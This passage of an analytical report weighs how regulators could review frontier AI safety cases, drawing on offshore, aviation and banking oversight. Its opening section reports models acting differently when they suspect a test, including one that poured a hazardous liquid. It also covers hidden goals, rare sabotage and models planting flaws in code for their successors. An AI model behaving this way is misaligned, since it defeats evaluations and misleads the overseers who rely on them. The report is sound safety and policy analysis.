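Results were similarly mixed for AI models controlling simulated robots. In *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. An obviously dangerous task might prompt both suspicion and caution, so this does not prove that suspicion made the model safer. In one case, a model reasoned that the test might call for refusing to pour a liquid, then decided that it probably called for pouring the liquid, and poured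 it.

A model can also behave worse because it believes it is in a test. Claude may have been more willing to attack real websites because Anthropic had told it they were simulated. Test results can therefore overstate or understate the danger, and a safety case needs evidence that the model behaves similarly when it believes the situation is real. Developers can make their tests more realistic, suppress internal signs that the model recognizes a test, or compare test results with records of ordinary use. None of these methods would reliably reveal a model that was waiting for a rare opportunity.

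Even perfectly realistic tests would have trouble ruling out rare behaviour. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no sabotage, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. If people then give the model 10 million similar tasks, a rate just below that limit would mean nearly 3,000 acts of sabotage. Most might be harmless or easy to catch, but the tests alone could not show that.

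Researchers can look for hidden goals in other ways, such as examining the calculations inside a model. They can also train a model to have a secret flaw and check whether auditors who don't know about it can find it. Success shows that the auditors can find that kind of flaw, but a goal that emerged by accident might look quite different.

### Keeping a safety case up to date

Developers cannot write a new safety case from scratch each time they change a model. One solution is to state in advance which changes the argument covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the pilot report claimed to apply to future models within a defined scope. This could save work on small updates, but a change as large as the one to Mythos Preview would need a new assessment. Anthropic published a separate *Alignment Risk Update* for that model in April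 2026.

Some researchers want "dynamic" safety cases, which software would update as evidence arrived. For example, the software could link the claim that a company's filters block 99% of dangerous requests to live test results. If the rate fell to 97%, the software would mark that claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depended on it, up to the top of the diagram. The company could then restrict the model until it had fixed the filters.

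*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes reusable templates for safety cases but identifies several obstacles. Live monitoring could produce more data than anyone can check, it would be hard for software to revise the argument when a model's behaviour changed, and the industry has no agreed standards for the data. Automatic updates work best for a number that someone has already decided to measure. They would be much less useful for a new kind of attack, because a person would first have to notice that the argument didn't cover it.

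If the safety case could change every day, a regulator would also need to know what it had accepted. It could approve the claims, the measurements and the limits that trigger action, and let the company update only the results. To lower one of those limits from 99% to 97%, the company would need permission, much as an offshore operator does before a material change.

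## Could a regulator know enough and act in time?

To judge a developer's safety case, or a change to one, a regulator would need access to the evidence, staff who understood it, the legal power to refuse approval, and a set point at which to decide. Offshore regulators get several such points in the life of a platform. AI laws focus on the release of a model, and the main ones in force or about to take effect do not require the company to wait for a regulator's decision before releasing it.

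### Before training, internal use or release

Offshore regulators review a platform at the design stage, before start-up and before any material change. A frontier model goes through similar stages:

| Stage for a model | Closest offshore stage | What a reviewer could examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Design notification | Computing power, data, security, plans for testing | Nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do |
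| Before wide internal use | Acceptance before start-up | The trained model and its test results | The company's own researchers are waiting to use it |
| Before release | None | Safeguards against misuse, plans for responding to incidents | Someone may already have stolen the model or used it to build the next one |
| After a major change | Acceptance of a material change | What changed, and which claims still hold | Changes are frequent and hard to rank |

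A platform becomes dangerous when oil and gas start flowing through it, whether or not the operator has sold any. The closest equivalent for an AI model is when the developer's own staff begin using it widely, because it could then damage the company's systems or escape from them. A law that applied only at release would take effect after these risks had begun.

Offshore regulators comment on a design notification without accepting or rejecting it. An AI regulator could do the same before training, when it could not yet sensibly approve a model's behaviour. It could check that the company's security was strong enough for the model the company expected to build, and agree on the tests to run after training. Training a large model usually takes months, so early notice would also give the regulator time to find specialists and prepare its own tests. That may be the easiest way to avoid a long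 delay at the end.

Lawmakers would still have to say which changes count as major. Anthropic (2026) suggested a workable definition in its *Advanced AI Framework*, although for a different purpose, deciding when a company must publish a new report. A change counts if the model is materially more capable than its predecessors in a dangerous area, or if the company offers a comparable model with materially weaker safeguards. The second condition matters because a company can make a model more dangerous without retraining it, for example by switching off a filter.

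### Models that help build their successors

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and AI models wrote 80% of the company's code, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A developer can use a new model to write its code before releasing the model to customers. If the model had hidden goals, it could leave a flaw in the code or data used to train the next one. A regulator that reviewed the model at release would be too late to prevent this, and when it reviewed the next model, it would have to find sabotage that the company had missed.

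Faster development also leaves less time for each review. Suppose a developer takes 100 days to produce a new model, and each model shortens the work on the next by a fifth. The next three models would take 80, 64 and 51 days. A regulator that needed 60 days for each review would fall behind at the fourth model.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed in an essay published on 30 November 2026 that a company that trains a significantly more capable model should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait considerably. The aim is to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which models build their own successors without human understanding or intervention.

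In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) estimated that if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but a delay of that length would probably help a regulator while being too short to solve the underlying problems.

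Anthropic has promised to try a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimated that this would delay the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thought the promise hopelessly inadequate. He imagined six more generations of Claude before AI reached a critical level, which would mean only 12 weeks of waiting in total.

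The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But other research continued, and Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

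A regulator could enforce a waiting period without understanding the model, which is one advantage over a safety case. Company records would show when training ended and who used the model afterwards. The hard part would be deciding which uses count, since an engineer might use the same model to repair a billing page and to speed up a training run. The rule would work best if the regulator examined the model during the waiting period and could then extend the period.

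### What existing laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), such a company's frontier AI framework must describe how it reviews risks when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The company must publish summaries of its risk assessments by the day it releases the model.

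SB 53 focuses on transparency, but it also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The office should therefore learn something about models that the public has never seen. But a company could use a model for most of those three months before the summary arrived, and it can propose a different schedule. The office mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and the law does not give it the power to reject an assessment.

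The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. California can therefore punish a company for lying in its risk assessment, but not for honestly publishing a weak argument.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to hire independent auditors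 every year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei classed all three states' laws as transparency laws and argued that AI now needed "more serious and binding regulation".

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must produce something much closer to a safety case. They must explain in detail why they consider a model's risks acceptable, what safety margin they have allowed, and what would make the explanation invalid. They send this in a report to the EU's AI Office by the time they release the model, although in some cases the full version can follow up to 15 working days later. They must update the report if something undermines it, and at least every six months for their most capable models.

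The code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require a company to restrict or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The main gap compared with the offshore regime is that the regulator does not have to accept a safety case before work begins. This matters most when a company has published a model's weights, because a recall would not remove the copies other people have made.

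| Law or code | Must the developer argue that its model is safe? | Who reviews the argument? | Can anyone refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | No, but it must publish summaries of its risk assessments | Nobody has to; a state office receives summaries on internal use | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, but it must publish similar information | A state office oversees compliance | No |
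| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | No, but it must publish similar information | Independent auditors check the company from 2028 | No |
| EU code of practice, for signatories | Yes | The AI Office | Not before release; the Commission can restrict or recall a model later |

### Anthropic's plans for a power to block

Amodei's June essay compared AI models to aircraft and said the government should block or reverse the release of any model that failed to meet high safety standards. The framework Anthropic published with the essay covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development. These companies would have to assess four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse.

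Every six months, each company would publish a risk report, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. The evaluator would see the unredacted report and have access to the company's most capable models. Anthropic wants the public version to be detailed enough that a reader would reach roughly the same conclusion about the risk as someone with all the company's information. This is a demanding standard for a redacted document, but the evaluator could test it by comparing the public and unredacted versions.

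A government agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models, or in extreme cases limits on models already in use. It could act if a company had not published the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. To prevent abuse, the law could bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, or require it to go to court for every remedy.

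The comparison with aircraft fits this plan poorly. The FAA certifies a new type of aircraft before passengers can fly on it, while the agency Anthropic proposes would mostly judge models "as deployed", using reports that might be months old. If Congress also barred it from making its own assessment, it could do nothing when the evaluator was wrong. Anthropic presents these limits as options, and they address the danger of political misuse, which the company experienced two days after it published the framework. But a regulator bound by all of them could know that a model was dangerous and have no grounds to act.

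Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), fills part of the gap. It outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. According to the passages Lifland quotes, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release, through a defined procedure meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

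Lifland supports the power to block but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research than block models whose safety has not kept pace with their abilities. A limit would be much easier to check than a safety case. But it would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research, and companies could partly get round it by finding more efficient methods.

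Amodei opposes pausing AI development. He wants a federal law that mainly sets a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance with it to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him about state rules and lawsuits, but called even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate".

### The charge of regulatory capture

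In his first essay on slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture when it asks for regulation. In this version of the charge, a leading company asks for rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals can, and offers its own experts to help write them. Scientific American reported that some sceptics see Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy, and that one warning came days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

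Some of Anthropic's proposals would clearly suit it. It already publishes the kind of risk reports it wants to make compulsory, so its competitors would have more new work. The revenue and spending thresholds exempt small companies, but a growing company would face all the costs at once on crossing them. The Institute for Security and Technology raised the same problem with a plan from OpenAI, and warned that a regulator that keeps revising its standards is "continuously open to influence" by the companies that know most.

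Other proposals would work against Anthropic's interests. Random assignment of evaluators in high-stakes cases would stop it from choosing a friendly one, and a 90-day wait would most hurt the company with the best model. Anthropic's motives are a reason for the government to write the detailed tests itself, or at least to publish what each company asked for, but they don't determine whether the rules are good.

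### A power to refuse without a procedure

The US government has already delayed a frontier model without a law on the subject. On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a wide release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies cannot treat such requests as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a left-leaning critic of President Trump, but the sequence of events supports its argument.

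Officially, these reviews are voluntary under Trump's order of 2 June. Some industry officials had wanted the government to receive a model 14 days before other trusted partners instead of 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR. The administration reportedly finished its framework for the reviews in early August but did not publish it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish it because Congress was working on rules for the same models.

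Keeping the standard secret defeats much of the purpose of a safety case. An offshore operator knows from the regulations what its case must show and can prepare the evidence years ahead. A developer that does not know the standard can only ask officials what would satisfy them, and nobody outside can tell whether the officials treated two companies alike. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model for a time, but wants Congress to require disclosure and allow companies to go to court.

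On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor to assess it. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure managers fix any problems.

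Banks arrange their own risk controls in much the same way, but a government supervisor also reads their reports. The accord includes no such supervisor. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the same event, praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. The accord does cover training as well as release, and it leaves open turning the measures into law. If Congress did so, the simplest improvement would be to send the auditor's report to a regulator as well as the board.

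### Are there enough reviewers?

AI overseers are much smaller than the established regulators. The following figures are approximate:

| Body | Staff | Annual budget | What it oversees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2025 | 2,800 | $950 million | 94 power reactors, and other uses of radioactive material |
| FAA's aviation safety branch, 2025 | Over 7,000 | $1.8 billion | Aircraft makers, airlines, pilots and mechanics |
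| HSE's offshore division, as planned in the early 1990s | 400 | £35 million | More than 200 installations |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million | Models that developers choose to share |
| EU AI Office, 2025 | Over 125, including those who promote AI | Part of the Commission's budget | General-purpose models and parts of the AI Act |
| CAISI, early 2026 | A few dozen | $10 million | Models that developers choose to share |

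The contrast is less discouraging than it looks, because there are only about five American frontier developers. HSE's £35 million is roughly £70 million in today's money, close to what Britain already spends on its AI institute, so money alone does not explain why Britain has a safety case regime for oil and none for AI. The institute has no legal right to see unreleased models, and most of the developers are in another country.

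The number of models matters more than the number of companies. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic alone introduced at least five models at or near the frontier: Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 pair, and Fable 5.1. If five companies kept up that rate, a regulator would receive nearly 40 models a year. Suppose that ten people spent six weeks on each review, and that each person worked 45 weeks a year. The regulator would need:

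38 × 10 × 6 / 45 ≈ 51 reviewers

Adding managers, lawyers, security staff and inspectors might triple that number, which would still be much smaller than the nuclear regulator's staff. CAISI could not afford this on its early 2026 budget, but Congress could easily fund it. Hiring would be harder. Interior struggled to compete with oil companies for engineers, and AI developers can offer far higher salaries. Recruits from those developers may also own shares in the companies they would regulate. A government could compete better for staff by paying more than normal civil service rates and by letting them use unreleased models and classified information that they could not see elsewhere.

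### When a deadline passes

Companies can reasonably ask for a deadline, since an understaffed regulator could otherwise delay a model for months without giving a reason. OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a federal law would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the evaluation was late. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity.

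Companies also tend to release models around the same time, because they respond to each other. Suppose a regulator needs 15 days of its whole staff's time to review a model and has a 45-day deadline. If five companies submit models in the same week, it can finish three reviews in time, and the other two models reach the public unreviewed. If it divides its staff equally among all five, it finishes none by the deadline. This gives a company with a doubtful model a reason to submit it at the same time as its competitors submit theirs.

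Under British offshore law, an operator cannot run a new platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case, however long that takes. But the operator can drill a well once a notice period has passed, unless the regulator objects. This works because the drilling takes place within a safety case that the regulator has already accepted. An AI law could likewise let a developer go ahead with a small update if the regulator did not object within two or three weeks, but require explicit approval for a model that crossed a new threshold of danger.

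Lawmakers could also pause the deadline while a company answered questions, or let the company release the model to a limited group once the deadline passed. Limited release would give the company some revenue and the regulator some evidence from real use. Neither measure would help if Congress never funded enough reviewers, because a growing queue would put pressure on the regulator to approve models it had barely examined. HSE let existing platforms keep operating while it worked through its backlog in the 1990s, but that was easier to justify for platforms that had run for years than it would be for a new model.

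### Supervising the company all year

Bank regulators watch each large bank continuously, because it can get into trouble at any time, and do not rely mainly on approving products. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American banks. These teams read daily, weekly and monthly reports, attend meetings, ask managers to explain their decisions, and investigate anything that looks wrong. They can demand almost any document and order changes without waiting for an application from the bank.

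The same approach would suit AI because a supervisor who already knew a company's systems would need less time to review each new model. The company would also find it harder to prepare for than a fixed test, since it could not know what the team would ask to see. Supervision would also cover internal use, theft of weights and the monitoring of models between releases. Giving each of five developers a team of 20 would take 100 people, about as many technical staff as the British institute had in 2025.

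Embedded evaluators are a step in this direction. Anthropic has begun working with outside assessors who have access close to an employee's, and Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to admit them. They could read internal messages, talk to the researchers who ran a test, and notice if a published report left out an awkward result. But an evaluator who is there by agreement cannot stop anything, and the company can end the agreement. The Boeing employees who represented the FAA also had excellent access, yet some knew about the dangerous simulator test and did not report it. Access helps the public only if evaluators are required to tell the regulator what they find and their income does not depend on the company.

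Continuous supervision also makes capture more likely. Supervisors spend years with the same managers, come to share their assumptions and may hope to work for them. They have wide discretion, and much of what they do is confidential, so outsiders rarely see a lenient decision until it goes wrong. Regulators can rotate staff, restrict the jobs they can take afterwards, and have a second team check their conclusions. Rotation has a drawback in AI, because a new team would have to learn the company's systems while the company was changing them.

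The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows that supervisors can know about a problem and still act too late. When the bank failed, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as for similar banks. They had already criticised how it managed the risks that ruined it. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The Federal Reserve later concluded in its own review that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

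An AI supervisor would face the same temptation to send one more letter instead of acting, especially if the company was important to the economy or the military. A fixed approval point could counter this by making the company solve old problems before it does something new. For example, the law could bar a developer from starting its next large training run while a serious finding about security or monitoring remained open. The supervisor could still waive the rule, but only in a signed document.
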